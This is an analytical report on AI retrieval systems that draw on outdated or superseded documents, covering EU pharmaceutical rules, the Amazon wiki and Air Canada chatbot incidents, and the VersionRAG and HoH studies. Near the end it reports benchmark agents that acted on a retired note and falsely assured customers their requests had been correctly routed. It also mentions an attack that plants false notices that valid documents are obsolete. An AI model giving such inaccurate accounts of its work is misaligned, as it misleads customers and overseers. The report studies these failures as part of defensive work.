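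EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from three industry bodies, including ISPE, although the EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. Industry speakers know best how factories would use the technology, but their organisations' members would benefit from a looser rule, so the drafting group has reason to look for evidence elsewhere too.

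Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the EMA is willing to relax the exclusion, but acknowledges that the agency hasn't said so. The EMA says only that it is still considering the consultation results and expects the workshop to produce a report.

In February 2026, the EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. By June 16, the expected publication date had slipped to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on November 4, so the exclusion is only a proposal and the final text may not contain it.

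### Who is responsible under Chapter 4

IFPMA (2026), an international federation of drug companies, says Annex 22 has its basis in Chapter 4, the documentation chapter. Three clauses in PIC/S's draft of that chapter set requirements for using AI.

Clause 4.23 covers manufacturing decisions that AI supports, such as whether to release a batch. A company that relies on electronic documents for these decisions must comply with all the EU's manufacturing rules, including Annex 11, and the clause refers to Annex 22 for the AI itself. Clause 4.24 makes the "regulated user", meaning the manufacturer or other company subject to the rules, accountable for the integrity of documents, records and data that AI produces or processes. A manufacturer therefore can't pass this accountability on to its software supplier. Clause 4.25 requires the company to include AI support in its quality system, whether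 the software runs on its premises or somebody else hosts it.

Under clause 4.24, the Purolea owner's explanation would fail in Europe, as it did in the United States. The clause is also broader than the warning letter because it covers documents that AI processes as well as those it produces. A retrieval system processes a procedure when it cuts the text into chunks and indexes them. If this separates a temperature from the version number that goes with it, the manufacturer would probably be accountable for the result.

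Although the manufacturer is accountable, the three clauses set no time limit for adding a new version to an index, and they don't require anyone to confirm that the old one has been removed. The draft does require control over the withdrawal of all documents, which could reasonably include copies in an index, but it doesn't mention such copies.

### Köllisch's controls for retrieval systems

The two European drafts and the Purolea letter don't mention retrieval or reference corpora, and no drug regulator appears to have written a rule that addresses them by name. *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (Köllisch and O'Connell, 2026) is an interview about controls that Ulrich Köllisch, an independent data integrity consultant, has proposed to fill this gap (GxP is a collective name for the industry's good practice rules). Köllisch thinks companies can extend existing guidance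 to cover retrieval systems, provided they control every stage, from choosing the documents to generating the answer.

In the system he describes, a user submits a question through a controlled application. The AI agent can search only the sources the user has permission to see. Its answer cites the records it used, and the user is responsible for checking them before any decision that affects manufacturing. The approved documents stay in a controlled knowledge base.

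The system also keeps an audit trail, a record of who used which version of a document and when. For each question, it contains:

- the user's identity and permissions, and the time
- the question and the answer
- the configuration of the system
- the identifier and version of every source retrieved
- any relevant actions that followed.

Recording the document's version in the audit trail is especially useful. Suppose the cream factory's new cooling procedure took effect on March 17, but the index contained the old one, version 3, until March 20. The quality unit could search the audit trail for every answer that used version 3 during those three days, find out who received them, and check the batches those people made. If the log recorded only "cooling procedure", the unit couldn't separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

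However, logging a version doesn't prevent anyone from using it. The audit trail would record version 3 on March 18 just as it would on March 16. The trail also depends on each chunk carrying its document's identifier and version, which a basic index doesn't store. Checking the source can also mislead the user, because the citation may open an old copy of the procedure, whose text will confirm the wrong answer. A safer citation would open the document's entry in the controlled knowledge base, with the document's current status at the top.

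Köllisch presents user permissions mainly as a matter of security, since connecting several databases gives an intruder more ways in. Permissions could also keep an agent from using superseded documents. The FDA's laboratories let ordinary staff open only current revisions, so an agent that inherited an operator's permissions could not find the old ones. An agent working for an investigator could still search the archive.

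The software needs its own version control. Köllisch recommends a model registry, a controlled store of approved model versions. Replacing the language model would create a new version, and so would changing how the system ingests documents or turns them into vectors. This makes sense because a new embedding model can change which procedure ranks first even if no document changes. His examples don't include revising a document, so a new cooling procedure would presumably go through document control alone. That avoids a new software approval every working day. However, if the factory added a properly approved cooling procedure for a second cream, that procedure might outrank the first cream's in a search, and a reviewer who read only the new document would have no reason to suspect this.

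Testing could reveal that sort of problem. Köllisch says companies can't test a language model against fully predefined results because its output varies. He recommends statistical methods like those factories already use to validate visual inspection. For instance, a factory might decide how many wrong answers it would accept, then ask the system 200 questions about the factory's procedures.

Köllisch answers "not yet" when asked whether an AI agent may perform tasks by itself in a regulated factory. He expects this to change once companies can show that a process without human approval performs at least as well as current practice.

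These controls are one consultant's proposal and have no regulatory force. The interview previews a conference talk and mentions a case study, but gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how much the controls would reduce mistakes. Köllisch cautions that the technology can't compensate for poor source data. A factory would still have to approve its procedures properly before giving them to the system.

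## Two incidents: Amazon's outdated wiki and Air Canada's conflicting refund rules

The outdated vendor threshold and the superseded cooling procedure are invented examples. Real cases are harder to find, partly because companies have little reason to publish what their AI tools read before something went wrong. Amazon did so in March 2026, when it linked a fault in its online shop to advice based on an outdated internal wiki. In an earlier case, Air Canada's chatbot and website gave a customer different rules for the same refund.

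### What Amazon and the Financial Times reported

Amazon's shopping website and app had several outages within about a week in early March 2026. The best documented began around 2 p.m. Eastern time on March 5. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that complaints on Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, peaked at about 22,000 and fell below 650 by 8:16 p.m. Amazon attributed it to "a software code deployment", the release of code to the live site.

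On March 10, the Financial Times described a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon engineers that day. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault affected a large part of the system. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, a detail that *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) credits to the Financial Times and *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) credits to CNBC.

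Quinn (2026) reports in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon published a reply to the newspaper on March 11. In the reply, Amazon says that one incident involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It disputes most of the newspaper's other points and says the newspaper has already corrected some of them.

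| Subject | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | AI-assisted changes were among the factors in a trend of incidents. | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and its cause was unrelated to AI. |
| Code | Some incidents were tied to AI coding tools. | No incident involved AI-written code. |
| Meeting | Amazon summoned engineers to a "deep dive" into the outages. | The meeting was a routine weekly review. |
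| New rule | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. | Amazon introduced no such requirement. |

The first two disagreements may be smaller than they look. An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then writes the code by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. The periods also differ, since Roytburg says the briefing note's pattern goes back to the third quarter, while Amazon's count covers outages in a single week. The disagreement about the approval rule is harder to reconcile. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as already in force, but Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, reports Amazon's denial.

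Amazon doesn't say which outage involved the wiki. According to the headline of Roytburg's article, the old wiki caused the website's crashes, which suggests that it caused the six-hour outage on March 5. But Amazon describes the incidents as unrelated and mentions only a code deployment in its explanation for March 5. An engineer could have deployed code based on outdated advice, so the two explanations are compatible, but no evidence connects them.

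### From the wiki to the outage

By Amazon's account, a wiki was outdated, an AI tool drew on it, an engineer took the tool's advice, and the resulting change affected more of the shop than it should have. A control could have worked at each of these four points.

The first chance to prevent the Amazon incident was to correct or withdraw the outdated wiki page. A drug factory would assign an owner and a review date to a procedure that staff rely on, but a wiki page can go unrevised for years. Withdrawing the page might have left the engineer without guidance, though. David Loker of the code review company CodeRabbit tells Nolan that large companies' old systems have less documentation and that this documentation is harder for AI tools to search. If the outdated page was the only one on its subject, the tool should have reported that it had found no current guidance.

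At the second link, the tool could have ignored pages that were overdue for review, or shown the engineer the page and its date. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the advice went beyond what the wiki stated. For example, a page might describe how two services used to be connected, and the tool might infer that it was safe to restart one of them. An engineer who searched the wiki for that conclusion wouldn't find it, so the tool would need to show which passage it had used.

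Amazon calls the engineer's part a "user error". An engineer who opened the page directly might have noticed an old date or the name of a retired system, but a tool's summary can omit both. Amazon doesn't say whether the tool cited its source, so it is hard to judge how careless the engineer was. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that they have stopped reviewing code. That is one person's impression, and it is about code, but the habit could plausibly extend to advice.

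A second engineer could also have reviewed the change before it took effect. Amazon had already made peer review mandatory for access to live systems at AWS, its cloud computing division, after a December 2025 incident involving Kiro, its AI coding tool. Amazon blamed that incident on misconfigured access controls, and there is no sign that an outdated document was involved. Peer review would help less with an outdated document, because the reviewer might consult the same wiki and agree with its advice. Checking the advice against the running system would be safer.

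The last control limits the damage any one change can do. An online shop can release a change to a small share of its servers first. This works whether the error came from an old document, a typing mistake or a misunderstanding. Amazon says the incident happened because its systems allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have". Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. This friction could be automatic checks, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial of a new approval rule.

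Amazon says only that it "addressed the issue and updated internal guidance", which could mean the wiki itself or the instructions for engineers who use AI tools. It doesn't say whether it looked for other outdated pages or for other engineers who had received the same advice. The FDA faulted Cosmetic Solutions for not doing a similar check of its earlier changes.

### Was the cause "unrelated to AI"?

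Amazon has a reasonable argument that AI wasn't the cause. An engineer who read the outdated wiki without any tool could have made the same mistake, and a better safeguard would have contained it either way. Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, is unconvinced and accuses Amazon of promoting AI tools to its staff, then blaming the staff when the tools contribute to a failure.

AWS's customer guidance partly supports Quinn. *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists, as a common mistake, identifying only human error without providing training or automation that could prevent it. Amazon avoided the worst form of this mistake because it also blamed the systems that let the error spread, but its explanation leaves out the AI tool. Whether AI contributed depends on whether the engineer would have found the old page without it, and whether the page would have looked as trustworthy as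 the AI's advice did. Amazon hasn't published anything that answers either question.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided a dispute over Air Canada's chatbot. The facts come from the tribunal member's written decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024).

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

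Moffatt bought a ticket in each direction and applied for the reduction on November 17. Months of emails followed. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay. Moffatt had applied the day before the flight home, so the request might have met even the stricter rule on the linked page, but the decision doesn't address this.

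Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and had negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

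Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why its page was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate. As a third defence, Air Canada relied on its tariff, the document that contains its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

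Moffatt had claimed $880. Air Canada's staff had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way, and the airline offered no evidence of a different price. Rivers added the taxes and charges that Moffatt would have owed in any case, for a total of $979.48 for the two reduced tickets. Rivers put the amount Moffatt had paid at $1,630.36 and awarded the difference, $650.88. With interest and tribunal fees, the total award was $812.02. The two ticket prices in the decision, $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36, so the damages appear to be $10 too low.

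The decision doesn't establish how the chatbot worked or where its answer came from, because Air Canada provided no information about it. The answer could have been a rule the airline had since changed, an incorrectly written script, or text that a language model made up. A prewritten script seems quite likely, because the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT was released and the answer named a deadline and a particular form. The case doesn't prove that a retrieval system used a stale document or that a language model invented a policy. Rivers didn't need to settle the question, because Air Canada was responsible for the statement whatever its source.

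### A stale document and a contradiction

Amazon itself described its wiki as outdated. Air Canada was making two contradictory statements to customers at the same time, which would have been a problem even if it had written both on the same day.

The two faults call for different searches. Air Canada could have found its contradiction by comparing everything it told customers about bereavement fares. It wouldn't have needed to know beforehand which answer was right, although someone in charge of the policy would then have had to choose. Comparing documents might not have revealed Amazon's error if only one page covered the subject. To find that kind of error, someone has to compare the page with the system it describes.

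Air Canada might also have prevented the contradiction by treating one text as the master document and the chatbot's answer as a controlled copy. Any change to the refund rule would then have included updating the chatbot's answer. The link in the chatbot's reply was a poor substitute because it left the customer to find the discrepancy.

The incidents also differed in who was responsible for checking the information. Amazon described its engineer's reliance on the AI tool as an error, while Rivers found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable. Some difference is fair, since an engineer is trained, paid to be careful and able to inspect the system. But Rivers's question about why one source should be more trustworthy than another also applies within a company. If Amazon provides both a wiki and a tool that reads it, an engineer needs a way to tell which pages are current.

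### What a record of the text would have shown

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers and companies using agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and make them available to investigators. For Amazon's incident, the most useful record would be the exact passage that the tool retrieved, with the page's version and date. Amazon's one-sentence account fits at least four different faults, and this record would help investigators tell them apart.

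| What the record might show | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tool found only the old page and reported it accurately. | Nobody had updated or withdrawn the page. | Review pages regularly and withdraw old ones. |
| A current page existed, but the tool retrieved the old one. | The search ignored which page was in force. | Exclude superseded pages from the search. |
| The page carried a warning that was missing from the retrieved passage. | The warning was lost when software divided the page into chunks. | Attach the page's status to every chunk. |
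| The passage didn't support the advice. | The model drew a bad inference. | Test the model, and show engineers the passage. |

A company can investigate an incident thoroughly and still not know what text the tool had read. AWS's *Correction of Error (COE)* describes a standard failure report, which covers what happened, the effect on customers, the root cause and the supporting data, "especially metrics and graphs". A graph of failed purchases would show when an outage began and how bad it was, but not which version of a wiki page the tool had read that morning. The company has to save that text when the tool retrieves it, because someone may correct the page as soon as the trouble starts.

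Even the full text wouldn't prove that the old page caused the advice, since the model might have given the same answer without it. An investigator could test this by asking the tool the engineer's question 20 times with the old page and 20 times with a corrected one, repeating the question because the model's answers vary. If the bad advice appeared only with the old page, that would be strong evidence that the page caused it.

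Moffatt supplied the evidence of the chatbot's words, a screenshot he had kept. Air Canada supplied a screenshot of part of a page, and Rivers inferred that this was the page behind the link. The decision doesn't give the date of the airline's screenshot, so the screenshot doesn't independently confirm the page's wording on the day Moffatt booked. A dated history of both texts would have settled that and shown whether the 90-day rule had once been official policy, in which case the chatbot's answer was outdated as well as in conflict with the page. Such a history probably wouldn't have saved Air Canada from liability, but the airline could have used a log of the chatbot's replies to identify other customers it owed money.

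### What public incident reports can prove

Amazon's statement is fairly good evidence that an outdated document can contribute to a failure at a large, technically capable company. Amazon had an interest in shifting blame from its AI tools to an old wiki. But admitting that its engineers work from outdated documentation is embarrassing, which makes the statement somewhat more believable. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have examined the wiki page or the tool's answer.

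The press coverage adds little evidence because the articles repeat the same statement from Amazon. Details also vary between accounts. The company's posted statement refers to "an AI tool", while the spokesperson quoted in Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* refers to "an agent". An agent might have searched several sources on its own, whereas a simpler tool might have answered from one page. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the senior-engineer reviews as fact, although Amazon denies them, and calls the incident a "wiki hallucination". A hallucination is something a model makes up, so a company that accepted this diagnosis might buy a better model and leave the old page in place.

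A tribunal decision is more reliable on the points the parties contested, because each side could challenge the other's evidence. But it covers only what the tribunal needed to decide. Rivers ruled on written submissions in a dispute over less than $900, and an inquiry into the chatbot's software would have cost far more than the claim was worth.

Neither case shows how often stale documents cause harm. Amazon disclosed the wiki's role while disputing a newspaper report, and might never have mentioned it otherwise. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a small claim for more than a year, which most customers wouldn't do. Many similar errors probably go unreported, but so do the times an AI tool reads an old page and nothing bad happens. To count wrong answers and estimate a rate, researchers need a collection in which they know the current version of every document, as Murshed had in *StaleBench*.

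## VersionRAG: answering from documents that exist in many versions

A company can remove an outdated vendor policy from its index, but publishers of software manuals and statutes often have to keep old versions because some readers need them. A programmer may have to maintain a system built on an earlier release, and a tax adviser may have to work out what a client owed for 2018. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval system for collections like these. A later revision of the paper tests newer models.

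### Why similarity search mixes versions

VersionRAG's main example comes from PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. In version 2.1, a component called torch.nn.Transformer gained a setting named "bias", which is on by default. If a programmer asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0, the correct answer is that the setting doesn't exist. But the collection holds seven versions of the page, and an ordinary vector search ranks the 2.0 page last. The pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 score highest, so a model that reads them will probably answer "True".

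The later pages match the question well because they discuss the bias setting, which the 2.0 page doesn't mention. The question also contains "2.0", but a version number has little effect on the vector of a whole passage. Unlike in the vendor example, where the search favoured an old document over its replacement, the search here favours the newer pages, so a rule that prefers the newest document wouldn't help. Deleting the old page would be worse, because it is the only evidence that version 2.0 lacks the setting.

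Some questions can be answered only by comparing versions of a document. One example is when TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models, gained NVFP4 KV Cache. The documentation describes this feature in every version from v1.2.0rc6 onward, but not in v1.2.0rc5, the version just before. A search could return any of the later pages, but each one shows only that the feature existed by that version.

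Stuhlmann and colleagues define the problem precisely. Write the versions of a document $d$ in order as $v_1 \prec v_2 \prec \dots \prec v_m$, and let

$$\Delta(d, v_j, v_{j+1})$$

be the set of facts about what changed between one version and the next. A change is explicit if some chunk in the collection states it, as a changelog (a published list of what is new in a release) usually does. It is implicit if no chunk states it. To find an implicit change, a system has to compare two neighbouring versions. A search that scores each chunk separately never makes that comparison.

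### How VersionRAG works

VersionRAG first finds the title and version of each document. It reads them from the file name or header where it can, and otherwise uses a language model to extract them. It then groups the versions of each document and puts them in order, such as PyTorch 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. It labels each chunk with its document's title and version.

The system also records what changed between versions. A language model extracts the changes listed in changelogs. For other documents, comparison software finds the lines that differ between each version and the next, and a language model briefly describes the differences. For one page of the manual for the Go programming language, the software found 193 differences between versions 1.22.0 and 1.23.0. One of the resulting records describes the new function Map.Clear and links it to both versions. When someone asks which version introduced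 the function, the system can look up this record and answer "1.23.0".

A language model classifies each question before the search. If the question is about which versions exist, the system reads the ordered list. If it is about a change, the system searches the change records. If it is about the content of a particular version, the system searches only the chunks labeled with that version.

This filter solves the PyTorch problem. If a programmer asks for the default value of another setting, dim_feedforward, in version 2.5, the system searches only the 2.5 page and finds 2048. Six other versions contain almost the same text, but the filter excludes them even if some of their chunks would score higher. Workstation clearance in a drug factory similarly removes the wrong instructions before anyone starts work.

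However, the filter works only when a question names a version. Otherwise, VersionRAG searches every version of the document. The procurement agent asked for the vendor threshold without naming a version, so VersionRAG as published could still have returned the archived policy. A company could add a rule that such questions refer to the version in force, but it would have to record which version that is, because the last one in the sequence might be a draft or an approved document that hasn't yet taken effect.

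### Results on software manuals and statutes

Stuhlmann and colleagues built two sets of questions. The 869 software questions cover 882 document versions from projects such as Python, Kubernetes and PostgreSQL. The 547 legal questions cover 355 versions of parts of five UK Acts of Parliament. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and reference answers from the documents. GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3-32B answered the questions, and GPT-5.4 graded their answers.

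Two systems in the comparison organise a collection as a graph, a network of linked facts. GraphRAG links the things that a text mentions, and TG-RAG also dates the links. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models.

| System | Software questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector search | 34.3–57.6% | 20.7–26.0% |
| GraphRAG | 24.1–39.0% | Not tested |
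| TG-RAG | 34.0–52.1% | 13.2–32.2% |
| VersionRAG without change records | 78.8–87.4% | 64.5–70.4% |
| VersionRAG | 84.2–94.4% | 67.6–74.8% |

On the software questions, the version structure alone raised accuracy by 21 to 47 points over ordinary search, depending on the model. The change records added another 5 to 8 points, almost all from questions about changes. Without the records, accuracy fell by an average of 14 points on questions about explicit changes and 28 points on those about implicit changes, but by no more than one point on other questions.

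VersionRAG stores its versions in a graph too, so Stuhlmann and colleagues tested whether the graph was necessary by building a simpler system that kept the question classifier and the chunk labels but not the graph database. With GPT-5.4 mini, the simpler system answered 85.5% of the software questions correctly, against 86.1% for the graph without change records. The difference is about five questions in 869, which could easily be chance. They made this comparison with only one model, but a company that already has a search index could probably get most of the benefit by labelling each chunk with its document and version and filtering on those labels. It would need change records only if people often asked when something changed.

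The gain over ordinary search is probably larger here than in a typical company. About a sixth of the software questions ask which versions exist and a third ask about changes, and ordinary search is badly suited to both. The researchers included roughly equal numbers of each type of question to measure separate abilities, not to imitate what people really ask.

The legal questions were harder for every version-aware system. Statutes have no changelogs, and a new version may be almost identical to the last. Between the 2012 and 2022 versions of one part of the Localism Act 2011, the only change to the law itself was the removal of paragraph 38(2), which affected 4 of the file's 351 non-empty lines. VersionRAG still answered about three times as many legal questions correctly as ordinary search did. The change records helped less than they did with software questions, adding 2 to 9 points,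 and for GPT-5.4 nano the gain was too small to rule out chance.

### Errors in the test and limits of the method

Because a language model wrote the reference answers, two of the researchers checked a sample of 120 against the documents. They found two wrong answers and two that were partly correct. The estimated error rate is 1.7%, but the sample is small and the true rate could be from 0.5% to 5.9%. The large differences between systems are reliable, but differences of one or two points may not be. A separate check of 306 answers marked by GPT-5.4 found that it should have rejected 2.5% of the answers it accepted and accepted 5.5% of those it rejected.

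In the audit, the researchers also sampled ten legal questions about implicit changes. For nine of them, a note in the statute already recorded the amendment and its date, so a system could find the answer in the text without comparing versions. No lawyer reviewed the legal questions, so the scores are better evidence of whether a system finds the right version of a statute than of whether it gives sound legal answers.

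Real archives often have gaps, so the VersionRAG paper tested the system on software manuals with intermediate versions removed. With every version present, VersionRAG named the correct version for 82% of the implicit changes. With only 26% of the versions left, it did so for 20%, but it placed 85% of the changes between the correct pair of remaining versions, so most of its answers were less precise rather than wrong. An answer based on an incomplete archive should mention the gap. For example, if the archive lacks Python 3.12, the answer should be "added after 3.11 and by 3.13", because "added in 3.13" could be wrong.

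Indexing mistakes last longer than a model's ordinary errors. If the language model misdescribes a change, the false record can affect every later answer until someone rebuilds the index. The question classifier can also fail. It recognised only 71% to 78% of questions about explicit changes, often mistaking the rest for questions about the content of a particular version.

### Version order and date order

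Both wrong reference answers in the audit resulted from putting versions in the wrong order. In one, the researchers' index placed a release candidate (a trial version issued before the final one) after the final release with the same number. Sorting by date doesn't work either. Python's developers, for example, maintain several lines of releases in parallel, and versions 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day. The documentation for 3.6.15 is more recent than that for 3.8.10, so a system that sorted by date would treat 3.6.15 as an update to 3.8.10, although it belongs to an older line.

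VersionRAG also has trouble with parallel release lines because it puts all the versions of a document into one sequence. Suppose developers fix a security flaw in Python 3.9 and add the fix to 3.8 a month later. The question "Which version fixed the flaw?" then has a different answer for each line. Stuhlmann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and didn't test such cases. They also left out documents that vary in other ways, such as a manual with separate editions for Windows and Linux.

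The researchers blame TG-RAG's poor results on its use of dates. It rejected most version numbers because they weren't valid dates, and ended up with 732 entries for dates and only 5 for versions. This explains its results on the software questions well, but TG-RAG also did badly on the statutes, whose versions are labelled by date, so it must have other weaknesses. The researchers ran it with its standard settings, and tuning might have helped.

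Even when dates determine the right version, the newest document may not be the one that applies. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) describes a model that was asked for the standard French corporate tax rate for financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2018. With a search of current law, the model answered 25% and cited a real article of the tax code. The same model gave the correct rate of 33⅓% when the search was limited to the text in force on the date in question.

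A document can also be issued well before the period it covers. US Revenue Procedures, for example, are official tax documents issued each autumn for the following year. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tested a simple rule that chose the latest one issued before a tax return was filed, and the rule was wrong in all 11 years tested. A person filing in April 2026 for the 2025 tax year needs the document from autumn 2024, but the rule picks the one from autumn 2025, which covers 2026.

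The same study found that choosing the right version doesn't ensure that a system finds all the necessary information. In a test on Korean law about small businesses, a search of the statute by date returned only correct versions but found just 16% of the provisions needed to decide the cases. A drug factory could have the same problem if the right version of its cooling procedure depended on a separate document about thermometer settings.

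A useful label for a company policy would therefore include the version number and the dates between which that version applies. The system would also need the date of the event in question, such as the day a factory made a batch of cream. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), an analysis of legal retrieval, adds that systems should distinguish the date a rule takes effect from the date someone enters it in the official record. An amendment entered late might already have applied for weeks.

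### Late and incomplete version records

A filter's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its labels. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked customers' identities at a financial institution. An automatic feed delivered a new policy that removed an extra identity check for some customers. The agent could not use the policy until a person approved it for the index, so it kept applying the old one and running unnecessary checks on these customers. The agent's own monitoring missed the problem, which internal auditors eventually found.

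The approval step kept unreviewed text from reaching the agent, but the new policy was already in force while it waited for approval. The paper recommends giving a policy's official effective dates priority over the date it was approved for the index. It also suggests treating a pending new version as a warning that the current one may soon be obsolete. An agent that saw this warning could ask a person before applying the old rule.

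An incomplete record of which documents have been replaced can be worse than no record. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked language models to check whether an answer cited a document that had been replaced. They used 48 pairs of internet technical standards, each made up of an older standard and the newer one that replaced it. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. When they also received a correct record of replacements, they caught nearly every outdated citation.

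Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors when it had only the documents, but just 1 when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. When warned that the record might be incomplete, the three models caught most of the errors that the faulty record had made them miss, but they also began to object to some documents that were still in force.

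A second model is therefore a poor safeguard if it relies on the same version record as the first. A company would do better to have one check use the record and another use only the documents, then send any disagreement to a person. An attacker could also exploit a model's reliance on such records by planting a false notice that a valid document is out of date.

### When old and current passages arrive together

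If no filter removes the old versions, the model has to choose between old and current ones. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then wrote 96,124 questions about those facts and used 10,000 of them for testing. They gave the models the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and told them to prefer the most recent information.

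A single outdated passage reduced accuracy far more than irrelevant ones did. When Llama 3.1 70B received the current passage and two irrelevant ones, it answered 93% of the questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading answers to 4%. Adding an outdated passage lowered correct answers to 81% and raised wrong or misleading ones to 15%. For the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers fell from 77% to 54%. Adding more irrelevant passages had little effect on either model, so the drop came from the outdated information and not just the extra text.

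The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 70B did better with the newest passage first, while Qwen 7B did much better with it last. A company that chose an order to suit one model might therefore get worse answers when it switched to another. Ranking old pages lower in the search reduced the share of searches with an outdated page in the first five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current page from 87% to 70%.

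These models date from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, but old passages still did harm in tests from 2026. Murshed compared two ways of managing an agent's memory that ranked the same statement first for every question. When the models were shown no dates, accuracy differed between the two methods by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for the other, depending on what else the search returned. A company that checks only whether the right version comes first could therefore miss most of the problem.

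Ahmed and colleagues tested a search that considered dates as well as relevance, using sets of one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were accurate, the search reduced the share of correct answers that the old documents overturned, with a drop of 4.6 to 10 percentage points. It could favour the outdated documents if the dates were wrong. In a separate test, models given only a current document followed it in 97% to 100% of trials, which is a further reason to filter out the others. Sulpovar and colleagues also tested a search that excludes archived versions.

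### Can a capable agent find the right version by itself?

One objection is that a good agent doesn't have to rely on the first few search results. It can open the documents, check their dates, and search again if the documents disagree. Stuhlmann and colleagues reply that such an agent would still encounter conflicting versions, but they didn't test one.

The best evidence comes from *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems built customer support agents from the files of invented companies, then updated the agents as the companies' policies changed. One company, an airline, had more than 10,000 documents and chats, including old drafts and superseded rules. Every finished agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences in results came from how the agents stored and searched their information.

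The results partly support the objection. Agents that could list, search and open files resolved 9 to 10 percentage points more requests than agents that used a search index over the same documents. An agent that opens a file can see its headings and check for words such as "draft" or "archived", which an isolated chunk may lack. In a test with a much smaller collection, adding clearly dated drafts that contradicted the rules did no harm. The systems that built the agents could read every file in that collection and discard the old ones.

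But the agents did worse with changed rules than with entirely new ones. Their success rate was 11 to 13 points lower when they worked from the original documents, but only 3 to 7 points lower when they used notes rewritten after each policy change. Rewriting the notes removed the old rule, much as a factory withdraws a superseded procedure. The notes are copies, though, so a company would need to check that the AI system had rewritten them correctly.

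Old versions also did more harm as they accumulated. Agents that had all the rules they needed resolved about seven in ten of the airline's requests, but only about one in three when they also had six or more outdated versions. Rules that change often may also be harder to apply, which could explain part of the drop.

Perhaps the most worrying result came when the researchers deleted the only current statement of which team handled requests to export audit logs. An agent should have left the team blank or asked a person. Agents from six of the seven builders instead sent every one of these requests to a team named only in a retired note marked as no longer applicable. They also assured customers that the requests had gone to the right place. Labeling an old document as retired may therefore not stop an agent from relying on it when it has nothing current to use.

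An agent must also recognise when it needs to search further. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 research tasks in which agents could search up to 100 times. The correct answer to each task followed from several records. Adding one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer directly reduced accuracy from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 82% to 16% for GPT-5.4. Agents often stopped early, and sometimes gave the wrong answer even after finding the records that disproved it. The added documents were false, not outdated, but an old policy can also tempt an agent to accept a direct answer instead of searching further.

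An agent can also fetch the current page and still not use it. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), researchers changed web pages and then asked AI search services follow-up questions about them. OpenAI's service fetched the new page but answered from the old one about 60% of the time. Anthropic's service never did this. The outdated answers used about a third less input text, which suggests that OpenAI's service was reading a stored copy, though the researchers couldn't confirm this from outside. So a log of fetched pages might not show which text the model read.

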